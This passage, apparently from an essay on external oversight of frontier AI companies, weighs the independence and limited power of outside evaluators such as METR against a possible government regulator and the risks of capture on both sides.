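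The reason Anthropic gave is a problem for any body in which competitors vote. A company that won't let its rivals read this evidence in a published report will not give it to them before a ruling, so B and C would have to vote on A's model knowing less than METR's six employees. An evaluator can also work for several rivals at once without any of them judging the others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

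### How independent are they?

Having no equity doesn't make an evaluator independent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on its requests for further access. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence but also that such offers could become very tempting.

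Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. These are fair objections, and an evaluator who fears losing access may soften a criticism. But METR earns nothing from a dangerous release, whereas B in the example could earn $2 billion.

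The larger limitation is that none of these evaluators can stop a model. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have a legal right to be there and the backing of a regulator. METR can publish its conclusions, but it must rely on the company or public pressure for any action. The outside panel in the derivatives market has much more power because its rulings bind everyone who holds a contract.

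### Regulators

Members of Congress have proposed regulators for frontier AI, and a regulator with power to block a release could fill that gap. It could demand evidence a company would rather keep private, pay evaluators with public money and fine companies more than they gain by breaking a rule. Its officials would have no product to sell, and a company that lost could appeal to a court. It could also see commercial secrets without passing them to competitors, which a consortium's voters could not do.

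Regulators can be captured too, by more familiar means. The people who understand advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them, so a regulator would have to hire from the industry, and its staff might hope to go back. The government may also have a stake in the regulator's rulings, for instance if it uses the models or wants to keep its country's companies ahead of foreign ones. An American regulator would then be able to decide whether its own side had broken the rules, as the United States could under Forethought's draft treaty. Other countries would have no vote and depend on American courts.

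Outside evaluators could limit this danger if they could publish findings the regulator disagreed with, but much would depend on who wrote the terms of their work. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The company knows more about the practical problems than almost anyone else, but it would be writing rules for the people who inspect it, much as the derivatives industry writes the rules for its outside panel.
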